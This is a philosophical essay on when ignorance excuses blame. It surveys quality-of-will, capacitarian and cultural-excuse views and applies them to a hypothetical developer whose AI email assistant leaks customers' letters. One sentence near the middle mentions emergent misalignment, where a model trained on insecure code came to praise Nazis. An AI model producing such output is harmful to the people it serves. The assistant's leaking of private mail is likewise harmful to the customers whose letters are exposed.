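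Angela Smith, a different philosopher from Holly Smith, doesn't think such awareness is necessary. In her 2005 example, you forget a friend's birthday and don't send her a card. Angela Smith thinks you can be directly to blame, because forgetting may express the judgment that your friend's birthday is unimportant. On her account, people are responsible for whatever others can properly ask them to justify, and your friend can ask why you forgot. Mara's customers can likewise ask why she never wondered about their letters, and in version 2 the honest answer is that she wasn't interested in what happened to them.

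Levy objects that this confuses having a bad attitude with being to blame for it. Perhaps blame also requires some control over whether one shows the attitude. Angela Smith accepts that, on her view, criticising someone morally is the same as blaming her. Holly Smith tries to separate the two. In her example, Clara strongly dislikes Bonnie but always holds back nasty remarks about her hair, partly to protect her own reputation. A teacher hypnotises Clara so that she stops caring about her reputation, and Clara then makes a cutting attack on Bonnie's appearance. Holly Smith says we can think worse of Clara for this but can't blame her, because the attack reveals too little of her moral personality.

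If Holly Smith is right, one failure to ask about a risk may not be enough to blame a developer, even if it reflects indifference. Customers would have a stronger case against a developer who had overlooked their interests release after release.

### What Arpaly and Harman say about mistakes of fact

Arpaly comes closest to blaming Mara in version 2. In *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, she argues that false factual beliefs excuse people only if the beliefs are honest. A belief is dishonest if someone would never have formed it, or would have given it up, had they cared about the right things.

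Sometimes an earlier omission is to blame, such as failing to make a check that a more caring person would have made, but Arpaly says that in many cases there is none. She recalls a man who said he did not believe that catcalls upset women, because no study showed it. Another man asked him whether we need a study to show that being punched in the face upsets men. Arpaly thinks the first man would already have noticed what everyone can see if he had cared enough about women's wellbeing, and she does not fault him for failing to do research. His belief therefore doesn't excuse him, and she doesn't need to trace it to an earlier act or omission.

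In a 2003 passage that Hartford quotes, Arpaly discusses an anti-Semite who holds false beliefs about Jews. She is concerned with the sinister desires that move him, and says she is not claiming that his belief is blameworthy. She would therefore blame Mara for releasing the assistant and deny that Mara's ignorance excused her.

Arpaly's examples are mostly of false beliefs, whereas Mara never thought about the matter. Arpaly's account seems easy to extend to her, since caring can lead people to ask questions as well as to drop prejudices.

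Harman's conclusion is harder to predict. When she extended Arpaly's view to beliefs in 2011, she included "failures to believe", which could cover a developer who fails to believe that her AI assistant is dangerous. But Harman was explaining moral ignorance, and she did not apply the view to mistakes of fact. She made an exception for moral beliefs that rest on a blameless factual mistake, which suggests that some factual mistakes are not blameless, but she did not say which.

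In the same paper, Harman discusses a doctor who, like Rosen's surgeon, forgets to check a chart and gives a patient a drug to which he is fatally allergic. Harman argues that Rosen hasn't shown the doctor to be blameless, because the doctor doesn't falsely believe that skipping the check is all right. But Harman doesn't say that the doctor is to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with Talbert as holding that blame requires awareness of what makes the act wrong. Nothing she says commits her to the view that factual ignorance is directly blameworthy whenever it comes from too little concern.

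### Missing what the evidence shows

Harman later found a problem for her own side in cases where people have all the evidence they need and still miss something. In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, Harman (2017) imagines Emily, an engineer, who has to rescue ten people from a building after an earthquake. She knows where every wall and person is, and she knows the relevant physics. Plan A would save nine people. Plan B would save all ten, but it takes some tricky reasoning to see that it would work. Emily thinks as long as she can before the oxygen runs out, doesn't find Plan B, and carries out Plan A, so one person dies unnecessarily. Harman thinks this makes Emily's act wrong, but that Emily is plainly blameless.

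The puzzle is how to excuse Emily while still blaming Sam, a slaveholder who thinks slavery is permissible. Both know that their act has a feature that in fact guarantees it is wrong. Sam knows that his act is slaveholding, and Emily knows that hers has a very complicated feature, that of being the removal of this wall with the people and rubble in these positions, under these physical laws. So the natural explanation, that Sam is to blame because he knows his act has such a feature, would apply to Emily too.

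Harman rejects the possible answer that Emily's act is wrong because it lets someone die unnecessarily, which she doesn't know, and not because of its complicated feature. The reason is a third case, in which Harry makes repeated sexual advances to a subordinate who has turned him down every time. He doesn't realise that this is sexual harassment, perhaps because he thinks harassment means explicitly offering someone a deal in return for sex. If his behaviour is wrong only because it is harassment, then Harry doesn't know what makes it wrong, and he is no more to blame than Emily. To blame him, we have to say that the repeated advances also make it wrong. But then it is hard to deny that the complicated feature of Emily's act makes it wrong too.

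Harman adds that Sam and Harry act as they do because they don't care enough to avoid acts of the kind they know they are doing. She considers two ways of arguing that this isn't true of Emily. First, Arlyss Gease's view implies that the complicated feature Emily knows about is only evidence of a moral reason against her act, not a reason itself. Harman doubts this, because the feature makes it the case that someone dies unnecessarily, which makes the act wrong. The second suggestion is that Emily doesn't fully understand the feature, but one could say the same of Harry. Harman leaves the puzzle unsolved but remains confident in the three verdicts.

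According to a summary by UNLV, her university, Abbate's *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact* (2020) explains why we should always blame the morally ignorant but not always blame people who make mistakes of fact. That fits Harman's verdicts on Sam and Emily. It conflicts with Miller's view that Clark, the father who confesses to his manager out of an excessive regard for honesty, is morally ignorant but blameless.

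Arpaly's idea of an honest mistake suggests another way to separate the cases. Emily still wouldn't have found Plan B in time if she had cared more about the people in the building, whereas Harry would have stopped if he had cared more about the woman he was pursuing, whatever he called his behaviour. Harman might ask why we should consider Emily's concern for the people rather than her concern to avoid acts with the complicated feature. A possible answer is that nobody could care about avoiding that feature without first working out that it leads to a death, which Emily couldn't do.

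A developer is like Emily if she has scattered evidence that her AI assistant leaks mail and tries hard to make sense of it, but misses a connection that would take a specialist several days to see. Another developer knows that her assistant attaches old letters to new messages, but doesn't consider this a privacy problem because she thinks privacy problems are about hackers breaking in. She is more like Harry, since anyone concerned about the people who wrote the letters would object to what she already knows.

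### Four questions about a developer who never asked

For most quality-of-will theorists, whether a developer is to blame for not knowing about a risk depends on whether she would have asked about it if she had cared enough about the people it threatened. Nobody can observe that directly, but the answers to four other questions are evidence of it.

1. What did she ask about instead?
2. How cheap was the question she left unasked?
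3. Would she have asked it if her own data or reputation had been at stake?
4. How did she react when someone told her about the risk?

Versions 2 and 3 of Mara's story are a good test of these accounts, because she leaves the same question unasked in both, once from indifference and once from overload.

Suppose that in version 2 Mara's notes list forty checks, covering sign-up, speed, billing and how the product will look to journalists, but none concerns harm to customers. She evidently had time to ask questions, and she spent it on whatever might spoil the launch. In version 3 she forgets to ask about private messages, but she also misses a billing error that costs her money and a fault that embarrasses her in front of investors. Overload tends to make people miss things of every kind, including things that affect their own interests, whereas indifference mostly makes them miss what they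 don't care about.

Mara would have needed a few seconds to wonder what the assistant might send to the wrong person, and perhaps an afternoon to test it on invented mailboxes, so she can't explain her failure by saying that finding out would have taken too much effort. Where finding out takes weeks, a developer who cares may reasonably put it off, or may try and fail. For example, given what Chen and colleagues found about quick looks at training data, someone who took one and saw nothing wrong hasn't shown indifference. However, not asking an easy question doesn't by itself show indifference, since the question was just as easy to ask in version 3.

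The third question requires some guesswork, but there may be evidence. If Mara checked before the launch that the assistant could not reveal her company's own internal mail, then she knew that such software can leak information. She thought of the risk when it threatened her own interests but not when it threatened her customers'. That would count heavily against her in version 2. In version 3 she might have connected the assistant to her own mailbox and her sister's without asking what it would do with them. She would hardly have done this if she had seen the danger and simply thought that customers didn't matter.

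This comparison can be unfair if it sets too high a standard. Nearly everyone thinks of risks to themselves sooner than risks to strangers, and most people would not call this contempt. Harman calls the concern that blameworthy people show "inadequate", which leaves a lot to judgment. It seems fairer to ask whether Mara took customers' interests seriously at all when they conflicted with her own than to ask whether she gave them equal weight.

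A developer's reaction when someone tells her about a risk is also evidence of how much she cares, especially if it comes before the harm. Arpaly's Solomon, a boy from an isolated, sexist community, believes that women are worse than men at abstract thinking. While he lives there, this can be an honest mistake. If he keeps the belief after going to a modern university and meeting women who are professors and students, it sooner or later becomes prejudice. Similarly, a developer's failure to think of a leak may be innocent until a colleague mentions one. How she responds is then better evidence of her concern than the original failure.

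Arpaly also describes "cover beliefs", which people cite as reasons although their conduct doesn't depend on them. For example, a violent homophobe who learns that homosexuality isn't a disease will find something else wrong with gay people. Suppose in version 2 Mara says customers accepted the risk when they signed up. Someone shows her that the terms never mentioned it, and she replies that leaks are rare anyway. When she is shown that they aren't, she says people who want privacy shouldn't use email. It is then hard to believe she released the assistant for any of these reasons. In version 3, by contrast, she switches off the sending function as soon as she hears about the problem, and writes to everyone whose letters might have gone astray.

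If these are the answers, Arpaly and Angela Smith have good grounds to blame Mara directly in version 2, without looking for an earlier choice that she knew was wrong. Talbert could blame her if she knew she was releasing the assistant unexamined, and would probably excuse her if she did not. In version 3, Mara shows no sign of ill will, so quality-of-will theorists should excuse her. Angela Smith may hesitate, because she tends to think that ordinary forgetting expresses objectionable attitudes. Capacitarians deny that blame requires ill will.

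### How the signs can mislead

It is easy to mistake an overloaded developer for an indifferent one, since both may fail to ask an important question that would take little effort. Arpaly thinks many mistakes people make because of sleep deprivation don't reflect what they care about. In her 2017 paper, Harman makes a related point about severe depression, which can weaken the connection between what a person cares about and what moves her to act. Her act then expresses less of what she cares about, so she may be less to blame. Exhaustion plausibly has the same effect. An investigator can compare Mara's conduct under pressure with what she does when she has time. If she routinely asks about harm to customers when she is rested, her workload probably explains her failure to ask better than indifference does.

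Angela Smith's supporters could answer that people under pressure drop whatever matters least to them, so a rushed week reveals more about what they care about than a quiet one. This is plausible if Mara drops customers' safety every time. But people who are short of time also deal first with whoever is chasing them. Investors call when a launch slips, whereas customers don't complain about a danger they haven't heard of. So a developer who fails to ask about a risk once may have been responding to pressure from investors rather than showing a lack of concern for customers.

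Concern about one harm can also keep a developer from noticing another. Suppose Mara spends three weeks making sure that criminals can't use the assistant to defraud elderly customers, but never asks whether it might leak the customers' letters. Much as in version 2, her notes would contain many questions but none about privacy. Here, though, her questions were about the same people whose letters were leaked. If she had cared more about them, she might only have worked harder on fraud, so her failure doesn't seem to come from caring too little.

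But someone can care about people's money and not about their privacy. Mara's reaction to the leak may show whether this was true of her. If she wonders why anyone minds, rather than treating the leak as seriously as a theft, she has a moral belief of the kind Harman criticises, and her work on fraud doesn't make up for it.

People are also quick to infer a lack of concern from the harm itself. Talbert (2017) doubted that ordinary forgetting, such as the missed birthday, is clearly blameworthy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks forgetfulness often tells us little about what someone values. He cites psychological studies suggesting that people see ill will where there is none, particularly when the results are harmful. A customer whose medical letters have reached her plumber is likely to find Mara callous in version 3 as well.

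One safeguard is to describe Mara's conduct up to the release to someone who doesn't know what happened next, and ask how much she seemed to care. Her attitude before the release was the same whether or not the assistant later leaked anything. If the evidence of her indifference looks convincing only once the leak is mentioned, it is weak. The safeguard can also count against a developer, because someone whose untested product happens to harm nobody may have cared as little as Mara does in version 2.

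The last difficulty is that nobody has direct access to another person's motives. Rosen's doubts about whether we can identify akratic acts seem to apply here too. A developer may not know her own motives either, just as Arpaly's Huck could not have said why he protected Jim. She may sincerely insist that she cares about her users even though that concern affects nothing she does.

But quality-of-will theorists have an easier task than volitionists in one respect. A volitionist has to establish what a developer believed at a particular moment, and she may have believed it only briefly. Indifference usually lasts longer and affects many decisions, so there is more evidence of it. Months of messages, budgets and discarded suggestions may show whether other people's safety ever influenced her decisions.

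Even a long record can mislead, because a developer who never mentions customers in writing may think about them constantly. Arpaly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that false moral beliefs are never honest mistakes. A similar rule seems fair for unasked questions. If investigators know only that Mara didn't ask, they should assume she was like Mara in version 3.

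## Whether the developer could have thought of it

Quality-of-will theorists excuse Mara in version 3, where she cares about her customers but is overloaded and never wonders what the assistant might do with their mail. Capacitarians think she may still be directly to blame if she could and should have thought of the danger.

The idea owes much to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote about negligence, the failure to take ordinary care not to harm others. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* quotes an exchange Hart imagined over a broken vase. One person says, "I just didn't think", and the other replies, "But you should have thought." Hart believed most people would normally accept the reply. Lacey's *Responsibility without Consciousness* (2015), a lecture in Hart's memory, opens with a passage in which Hart defends holding people responsible for failing to consider a situation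 and its dangers before they act. Rudy also takes from Hart the idea that, to be held responsible, a person must have had a fair opportunity to use her abilities.

Tort law, which lets injured people claim damages, generally applies an objective standard of care. A court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in her position, or with a competent member of her profession, and it usually doesn't matter that she did her best. A developer may therefore have to pay for an oversight she was unable to avoid. Capacitarians are concerned with blame, so they also ask what this particular developer was able to notice.

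### The dog in the van

The best-known case comes from George Sher's book *Who Knew?* (2009), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a hot day with the family's dog in the back of the van. Collecting the children has never taken long, so she leaves the dog there. But she finds a dispute about misbehaviour and an ill-judged punishment, spends several hours sorting it out, and forgets the dog. When she gets back, it is unconscious from the heat.

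Alessandra seems to be to blame. But she never decided to leave the dog for hours, and nothing suggests she didn't care about the dog, so volitionists and quality-of-will theorists have trouble blaming her. Leaving a dog in a van for a couple of minutes doesn't seem wrong either, and she couldn't have predicted the dispute. Capacitarians say she is to blame for the omission itself, although she didn't know she was omitting anything.

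Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reply that in cases like this there is usually an earlier failure to guard against forgetting. For example, one might say that Alessandra should have set an alarm on her phone before she left the van. Rudy gives an example that makes this reply harder to defend. Jill is baking for her son's small birthday party and calls the other parents to ask about allergies. Only Rob reports one, his daughter's severe allergy to nuts. Jill turns to other tasks, forgets, and puts nuts in the cake. She could have hung a huge warning sign above the oven or had her husband text her every ten minutes, but a reasonably prudent person doesn't do such things to remember one fact. Rudy concludes that Jill neglected no precaution, and that she is to blame simply because she could have remembered and has no excuse for forgetting.

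### Capacity, opportunity and a norm

Rudy, who now publishes as Fernando Rudy-Hiller, set out the capacitarian test in 2017. Someone who lacked a relevant piece of awareness is to blame for lacking it if she meets three conditions:

1. She had the capacity to become aware of it.
2. She had a fair opportunity to use that capacity.
3. She ought to have been aware of it.

Rudy adopts a list of the relevant capacities from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. People use some of them by deciding to, as when they turn their attention to something or ask themselves a question. Others work without a decision, such as the capacity to remember, to notice, or to think of something at the right moment. Rudy adds the ability to see that a fact matters morally and to act accordingly.

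Volitionists object that people don't control whether they remember something. Rudy answers that volitionists have the wrong idea of control. On his account, a person controls whether something happens if she has the abilities needed to make it happen and a fair opportunity to use them, even if she doesn't use them. The surgeon who forgot to check her patient's chart therefore controlled whether she remembered to check it. She is to blame for forgetting, even if she made no earlier choice that she knew was wrong. But Rudy thinks she is less to blame than if she had knowingly skipped the check.

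He presumes that normal adults have the necessary abilities and opportunities unless there is evidence otherwise. It would count as evidence if the surgeon had a neurological disease that damages her memory, if she nearly always forgot the chart, or if she was exhausted, on her third consecutive twelve-hour shift in an underfunded hospital.

Because the test requires that she ought to have been aware, it does not make people blameworthy for every fact they miss. Capacitarians derive this requirement from ordinary moral duties. Mara must not expose her customers' letters, and she can hardly avoid doing so if she never thinks about where they might go, so she ought to think about it. This duty concerns what she should have in mind, unlike a duty to find out, such as a duty to run a test. Some philosophers deny that anyone can have a duty to have something in mind, because they think people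 are only obliged to do what they can do intentionally. Rudy agrees that people are only obliged to do what they can, but he thinks remembering and noticing count, since they too are exercises of people's abilities.

Capacitarians can blame Mara in version 1 because she is aware that she may be missing something, and they accept actual awareness as well as the capacity for it. They can also blame her in version 2, because she had the time and ability to think about private messages and her indifference didn't make that too difficult. In version 4 nobody in her trade asks the question, which may have made the danger, or her duty to think about it, too hard for her to see. In version 5 she is excused because she did what her abilities allowed. Their theory makes the greatest difference in version 3, where the answer depends on what she was able to think of and how heavy her workload was.

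### Disagreements among capacitarians

Sher doesn't think blame requires control. He thinks a wrong act is a person's own, in the way blame requires, if its wrongness is connected to her in the right way. For example, she may have known the act was wrong and chosen it anyway. Or she may have failed to notice that it was wrong, where that failure fell below the standard that applied to her and came from the attitudes, habits and traits that make her the person she is. Alessandra forgot the dog because she is devoted to her children and anxious about conflict. Neither trait is a moral flaw, and the first is probably a virtue, but Sher thinks she is still to blame for what resulted.

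Clarke keeps the requirement of control but denies that people are obliged to notice things. He thinks there are only standards for noticing, and that someone who falls below them is ignorant in a faulty way but not necessarily to blame for the ignorance. On his view, Mara in version 3 could be to blame for releasing the assistant but not for failing to think of the danger. Clarke therefore rejects the volitionists' claim that blame for an ignorant act has to come from blame for the ignorance. Rudy accepts that claim and criticises Clarke's distinction between faulty and culpable ignorance.

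Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control* (2020), start from the fact that people have to manage more information than they can attend to at once. They argue that someone who unwittingly fails to do what he should is to blame because he wasn't appropriately vigilant, meaning that he didn't manage information as well as we can reasonably demand of creatures with minds like ours. In *Responsibility and Vigilance* (2017), Murray argues that vigilance is a distinct capacity that gives people direct control over how aware they are. He wants to keep both the link between responsibility and control and the claim that people who fail unwittingly can be responsible, where other philosophers gave up one or the other.

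An investigator would look for different evidence under each account. Sher would look for what in Mara kept the danger out of her mind, such as a tendency to concentrate on one problem until she has solved it. Murray and Vargas would look at how she divided her attention among the jobs that overloaded her, and whether it was reasonable to ask her to keep some of it for customers' privacy.

### Imagining a failure and remembering a stove

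In one of Clarke's cases, a house burns down because someone forgot to turn off the stove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him Frank and adds that he had never forgotten it before. Frank knew that the stove was on, Alessandra knew that the dog was in the van, and Jill knew about the allergy, but in each case the knowledge didn't come to mind.

Mara had no such belief about her assistant. Nobody had told her that it might send a customer's letters to a plumber, and she had never known it. She would have had to work out the danger herself, and the fact that ordinary adults can remember a stove is little evidence of whether she could have done that.

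One of Rudy's examples is closer to Mara's case. Paul comes home and finds his wife on the sofa with red, watery eyes. He either fails to notice her eyes or doesn't infer that anything is wrong. Rudy thinks he should and could have realised that she had been crying. Paul didn't need to remember anything, only to take one easy step from what was in front of him. Some failures of imagination are similar. Mara knew that the assistant could open every message in a customer's mailbox and wrote to anyone the customer named. It was a short step from there to the thought that it might put something from the mailbox into a message to the wrong person.

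Emergent misalignment is at the other extreme. A developer in 2024 could not easily have inferred that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis, so there is good reason to doubt that the developer had an unused capacity to foresee it.

A person can decide to ask what could go wrong, and Mara had asked questions of this kind on earlier projects. But which dangers then occur to her depends on her knowledge, her experience and to some extent luck. If she had spent an afternoon on the question and written down ten dangers, but not this one, it would be odd to say that she had the capacity and failed to use it, because she did use it and it wasn't enough. In version 3, though, she never asked, so the case against her is much closer to the case against Frank.

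Rudy's presumption in favour of capacity needs adjusting as well. It is fair to presume that an adult can remember a stove, because nearly all adults can. Few people can foresee how an AI system will go wrong, so an investigator shouldn't presume that a developer could. The investigator needs evidence, such as the developer's training, her earlier projects, and the dangers she raised when she reviewed colleagues' systems.

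### Seven projects in ten

Capacitarians disagree about what shows that someone had a capacity she didn't use. Clarke and Rudy look at whether she has noticed such things in the past. Sher asks whether she would have noticed in a suitable range of similar hypothetical situations. Both approaches need a standard for how often she must notice and which situations count as similar.

Suppose that Mara has worked on ten earlier projects that handled customers' private information, and that in seven of them it occurred to her, unprompted, that the information might reach the wrong person. Another developer, Tom, has released a similar assistant with the same fault, but he thought of this risk in only two of his ten projects. Suppose too that each of them would think of it about as often in ten more projects of the same kind, so that Clarke and Sher would be using the same figures.

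If a capacity requires success more than half the time, Mara could have thought of the danger and Tom could not. If it requires success nine times in ten, neither could, and if a single success is enough, both could. Critics such as Levy think one success is too low a bar, because it would make many people blameworthy who seem innocent. But nine in ten seems too high, since it would excuse Mara because she misses the danger three times in ten, and only the most reliable developers could ever be to blame for a lapse. A threshold in between seems sensible, but the theory gives no reason to choose five in ten over six. Alessandra might not reach even a modest threshold, because a parent caught up in a dispute like hers might rarely remember the dog.

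Which projects count as similar can matter more than where the threshold is set. Suppose Mara was overloaded during four of her ten projects, and two of those four involved software that composed and sent messages by itself.

| Projects that count as similar | How often Mara thought of the danger |
|---|---|
| All ten | 7 of 10 |
| Those at an ordinary pace | 6 of 6 |
| Those during which she was overloaded | 1 of 4 |
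| Those in which the software sent messages by itself | 0 of 2 |

With a threshold of one half, Mara had the capacity if we count all ten projects, but not if we count only those done under a heavy load, as this one was. Tom's result can change too. Suppose his two successes were his only two projects for hospitals. His assistant also handles letters to doctors, so if we count only projects involving medical information, he thought of the danger every time. We can therefore choose the comparisons so that Tom had the capacity and Mara lacked it.

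There are some limits on which projects can count as similar. If a project had to match the release in every respect, only the release itself would count, and the developer failed to think of the danger there. Nobody would then ever have a capacity that she didn't use, so capacitarians could never blame anyone for a lapse. A small group of projects is also weak evidence of whether a developer could have thought of the danger. If Mara had a seven in ten chance of thinking of it on each project, she would still miss it on two projects in a row about 9% of the time.

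Given Rudy's distinction between capacity and opportunity, an investigator would count Mara's workload twice by using it to show both that she lacked the capacity to think of the danger and that she lacked a fair opportunity to do so. It seems better to judge her capacity by the projects she did at an ordinary pace, where she thought of the danger every time. The drop to one in four is then evidence that overload interfered, but it doesn't settle whether overload interfered enough to excuse her. Sher thinks that Alessandra's few hours of stress do not excuse her, while Rudy thinks that a surgeon's third consecutive long shift might excuse the surgeon, and Mara's month of overwork may fall anywhere between them. By contrast, the fact that the software sends messages by itself does bear on Mara's capacity, because it affects what kind of danger she had to foresee.

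Tom's excuse, that he nearly always misses this danger, is a strange one. Rudy says that a surgeon who nearly always forgets the chart may have a further duty to make up for it, for example by asking colleagues to remind her. Similarly, if Tom knew or could easily have realised that he overlooks risks to privacy, he should have asked somebody else to look for them, which he could surely have done.

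His record might also understate what he can do. Nelkin and Rickless point out that someone may have a good capacity to remember certain things but seldom use it because she doesn't care about them. If the hospitals' contracts imposed penalties for leaks, Tom's perfect record on those two projects would suggest that he thinks of leaks when they would cost him money. Sher raises the opposite worry, that someone with a good record may have since lost the capacity. A developer who last worked on privacy ten years ago might no longer have the habits that her old projects show.

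### Whether noticing can be expected

Levy objects that capacitarians can't explain why it is reasonable to expect someone to avoid a lapse. Frank can't reason from a fact he isn't aware of, so the thought of the stove would simply have to occur to him. Levy says that to expect this is to expect him to do right "by chance or by some kind of glitch" in his agency.

Capacitarians reply that if someone has shown a capacity in the past, and nothing obvious is preventing her from using it now, it is reasonable to expect her to use it. This is true if "expect" means "predict". We can predict that Frank will remember the stove, because he always has. But Levy is asking what Frank could have done, at that moment, to make himself remember. Murray has a better answer, since he thinks that vigilance takes effort and that people can put in more or less effort. Levy responds that Frank would first have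 to realise that his mind was wandering, and he can't decide to realise that either.

The objection has less force against developers than against Frank, because much of their work happens in planned stages. Mara can schedule an hour before every release to ask what might go wrong, or have a colleague ask her. If she does neither, she has omitted an action, and she has the kind of control over that omission that Levy requires. But blaming her for it would rest on a duty to inquire, and volitionists would ask whether she realised she had that duty.

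### Whether a lapse deserves blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection from Matt King, Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd. When we blame someone for a choice or for ill will, it is clear what we are blaming her for. An unwitting lapse involves neither, so King suspects that capacitarians have simply added a new ground for blame to get the verdicts they want. Moore and Hurd ask capacitarians for a plausible account of why the person deserves blame.

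Sher holds that blame responds to the whole person, including the traits that caused her lapse. Moore and Hurd don't see why it should matter morally that the mental machinery that produces a person's choices also produced something she didn't choose. Angela Smith also rejects Sher's account. She blames people for forgetting only when it reflects their judgments about what matters. If something in a person merely caused the lapse, Smith argues, that person is responsible for it only as a cause is responsible for its effect.

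Suppose that in version 3 Mara overlooked the danger because she was thinking hard about how to make the assistant easy for elderly customers to use. On Sher's account, she is responsible for the lapse because her thoughtfulness is part of who she is and caused it. Smith would say that the lapse reflects no judgment that the customers' letters are unimportant. This seems right, and it is hard to see why Mara should deserve blame because her thoughtfulness distracted her. Sher does limit responsibility to what comes from the features that sustain a person's normal thinking. But he includes the brain mechanisms behind her thoughts among these features, which makes his kind of responsibility harder to distinguish from mere causation.

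Clarke and Rudy are less exposed to this objection because they don't rely on where the lapse came from. They can say that Mara deserves blame because she had everything she needed to avoid the harm and nothing prevented her from using it. That is enough only if an unused ability is a kind of control, which volitionists deny. Capacitarians also point out that people readily blame Alessandra, but Levy, like Talbert, suspects that people react this way largely because they see the harm.

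### When the work is new

In 2019 Rudy accepted that his earlier conditions don't make it reasonable to expect people to avoid lapses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that the person must have been aware of the risk that she would fail to notice something, and must have known how to prevent that failure in the circumstances. When these conditions aren't met, he thought, people are entitled to rely on their minds to work properly without special effort.

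The encyclopedia applies this to Frank. Halfway through cooking, he learns that friends who can't eat gluten are coming, so he changes his plans, which he has never had to do before. Then he is so busy being a good host that he forgets the stove, and the kitchen catches fire. He had always remembered the stove ordinarily, and he had no experience that would have led him to expect that entertaining unexpected guests would make him forget it. On Rudy's revised view he is blameless. Rudy concluded that people typically don't deserve blame for such lapses, although he thought other kinds of responsibility might explain why we react to them as we do.

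Developers who build something new are often in Frank's position. Suppose Mara has spent years building programs that do only what the customer clicks on, and is now building her first assistant that acts by itself. Her usual way of checking for problems has always worked, and nothing has shown her that it misses the dangers of this kind of software. On the revised view, she has an excuse if she had no idea that she might overlook something, perhaps even if she wasn't overloaded.

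On the other hand, a developer generally knows when she is working on something new, and most developers know that new systems fail in ways their makers didn't think of. It isn't clear whether this is enough to meet Rudy's condition. If it is, nearly every developer of a new system counts as aware of the risk. If she must suspect something more definite, such as that she is neglecting risks to privacy, few developers will count as aware, and the people building the least understood systems will have the best excuse.

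If general awareness is enough, the developer must still know how to avoid missing the danger, and this is harder for her than for Frank, who could have set a timer. She may be sure she is overlooking something but, like some of the IBM developers, have no guidance on how to find it. But she doesn't always need to know where to look. She can ask someone outside the project to try to make the assistant misbehave, or give it to a few customers first and read their complaints. In version 3, if Mara knew she was overloaded and likely to overlook things, and that a colleague could have reviewed the assistant, she meets both conditions and may be to blame.

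The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about the revised view. First, the view won't satisfy people who feel sure that Frank is to blame, and accommodating that feeling was one of capacitarianism's main attractions. Second, it may actually be a tracing view. If someone knew that she might miss something and didn't make an extra effort, that omission looks like a separate benighting act, even if it came only a moment before the lapse.

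Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *A Capacitarian Account of Culpability for Negligence*, still uses capacities to explain moral and legal responsibility for negligence. This need not conflict with his 2019 conclusion, which concerns people who had taken every precaution a reasonably prudent person would take. A developer who skipped such a precaution can't rely on that conclusion, however new her system was.

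## Whether the industry's culture excuses or condemns

In version 4 of Mara's story, nobody in her trade asks what an assistant might do with the mail it can read. She could say that she did what any developer in her position did. Her customers could answer that the whole trade was careless and she was part of it. Philosophers had a similar argument about ancient slavery and everyday sexism long before AI assistants existed.

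### Ignorance that people choose

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that ignorance can itself be voluntary. He used the term affected ignorance for cases where someone wants not to know, either to have an excuse for sinning or so that the knowledge won't hold him back. He also described a hunter who wants his enemy dead, shoots at what he takes for a stag, and kills the enemy. The hunter's ignorance doesn't explain the death, since he would gladly have killed the man knowingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern form of this distinction. A person acts *from* ignorance if she would have acted differently had she known, and merely *in* ignorance if she would have done the same. Philosophers usually assume that only acting from ignorance can excuse.

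In 1994 the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that much apparent cultural blindness is affected ignorance. She was attacking what she called the inability thesis, the claim that a culture can make people unable to know that certain acts are wrong and so exempt them from responsibility. Benson's 2001 reply, *Culture and Responsibility*, picks out three of her objections.

Moody-Adams objects that people who defend the inability thesis often show only that the wrongdoers didn't believe they were doing wrong, which would also be true if they had refused to look. Free Greeks benefited from slavery, so they had a motive not to examine it. She also thinks the thesis encourages self-deception, because it lets us deny that ordinary, decent people can do terrible things and lets us judge our own ancestors too kindly. Finally, she argues that a culture is not an agent and continues only because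 individuals choose to carry on its practices, so the individuals are to blame.

In Mara's case, the objection about evidence is that her colleagues' silence doesn't show they were unable to ask. The objection about agency is that "this is how the industry works" partly describes what Mara keeps doing, since every release without the question makes it easier for the next developer to leave it out.

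### When people cannot see the wrong

Benson agrees that people often use culture as an excuse too freely. He argues only that some cultural influences exempt some people from responsibility for some of their wrongs.

His first example is Aristotle, who examined slavery despite a strong incentive not to. Aristotle knew of objections to it and didn't accept the usual Greek justifications, yet he concluded that some kinds of slavery were natural and therefore appropriate. Benson thinks he was at least as likely to have been unable to see the wrong as to have clung to a convenient belief. Slavery also made the evidence against it hard to find, because an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to learn what they were capable of.

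Benson's stronger example is a man born into slavery who more or less accepts it. Before he could question slavery, he would need to think of it as an institution that people could change rather than a fact of nature. Moody-Adams says that anyone who has learned a language can form the thought that there are no slaves. Benson replies that this is not the same as being able to imagine a society without them. Aristotle considered the idea of tools that would anticipate their owners' wishes and make slaves unnecessary, but this brought him no closer to seeing that slavery was wrong.

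Benson thinks it would be unfair to expect the slave to work out the truth, even if he could have. Moody-Adams might say we should forgive him because working it out was so difficult. But we forgive people who are to blame, and Benson thinks extreme difficulty is a reason to blame them less in the first place. He also turns her point about self-deception around, arguing that if we assume other people's ignorance is chosen, we can become smug about what we would have seen in their place.

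The dispute also affects how we explain reform. Benson credits Tracy Isaacs, who responded to Moody-Adams in 1997, with showing how rejecting the inability thesis could lead to an account of moral progress. If a culture left nearly all its members unable to recognise a wrong, it is hard to see how any of them could begin to correct it. Benson answers that a culture rarely affects all its members in the same way, and rarely affects all of a person's moral abilities. At an AI company, someone who answers customer complaints might see a harm that the people who train the model never encounter.

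Cheshire Calhoun had already defended a cultural excuse in *Responsibility and reproach* (1989), which is about wrongs that feminists criticise but society accepts. She argues that individuals are not to blame for taking part in such wrongs when social acceptance and the lack of widespread criticism keep them from noticing that they are wrongs. According to *Relating Responsibly*, she calls these situations "abnormal moral contexts" and denies that the wrongdoing must come from a culpable flaw in the person.

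If a practice is excusable because it is normal, and nobody criticises people who have an excuse, the practice will stay normal and therefore excusable. Calhoun therefore thinks it is sometimes reasonable to reproach people who are not to blame, because reproach makes a moral standard public and conveys that it is binding. On her view, the customer whose letters reached the plumber could reasonably tell Mara that she ought to have thought about them, whether or not Mara deserved blame. Mara could not then plead the same ignorance about her next release.

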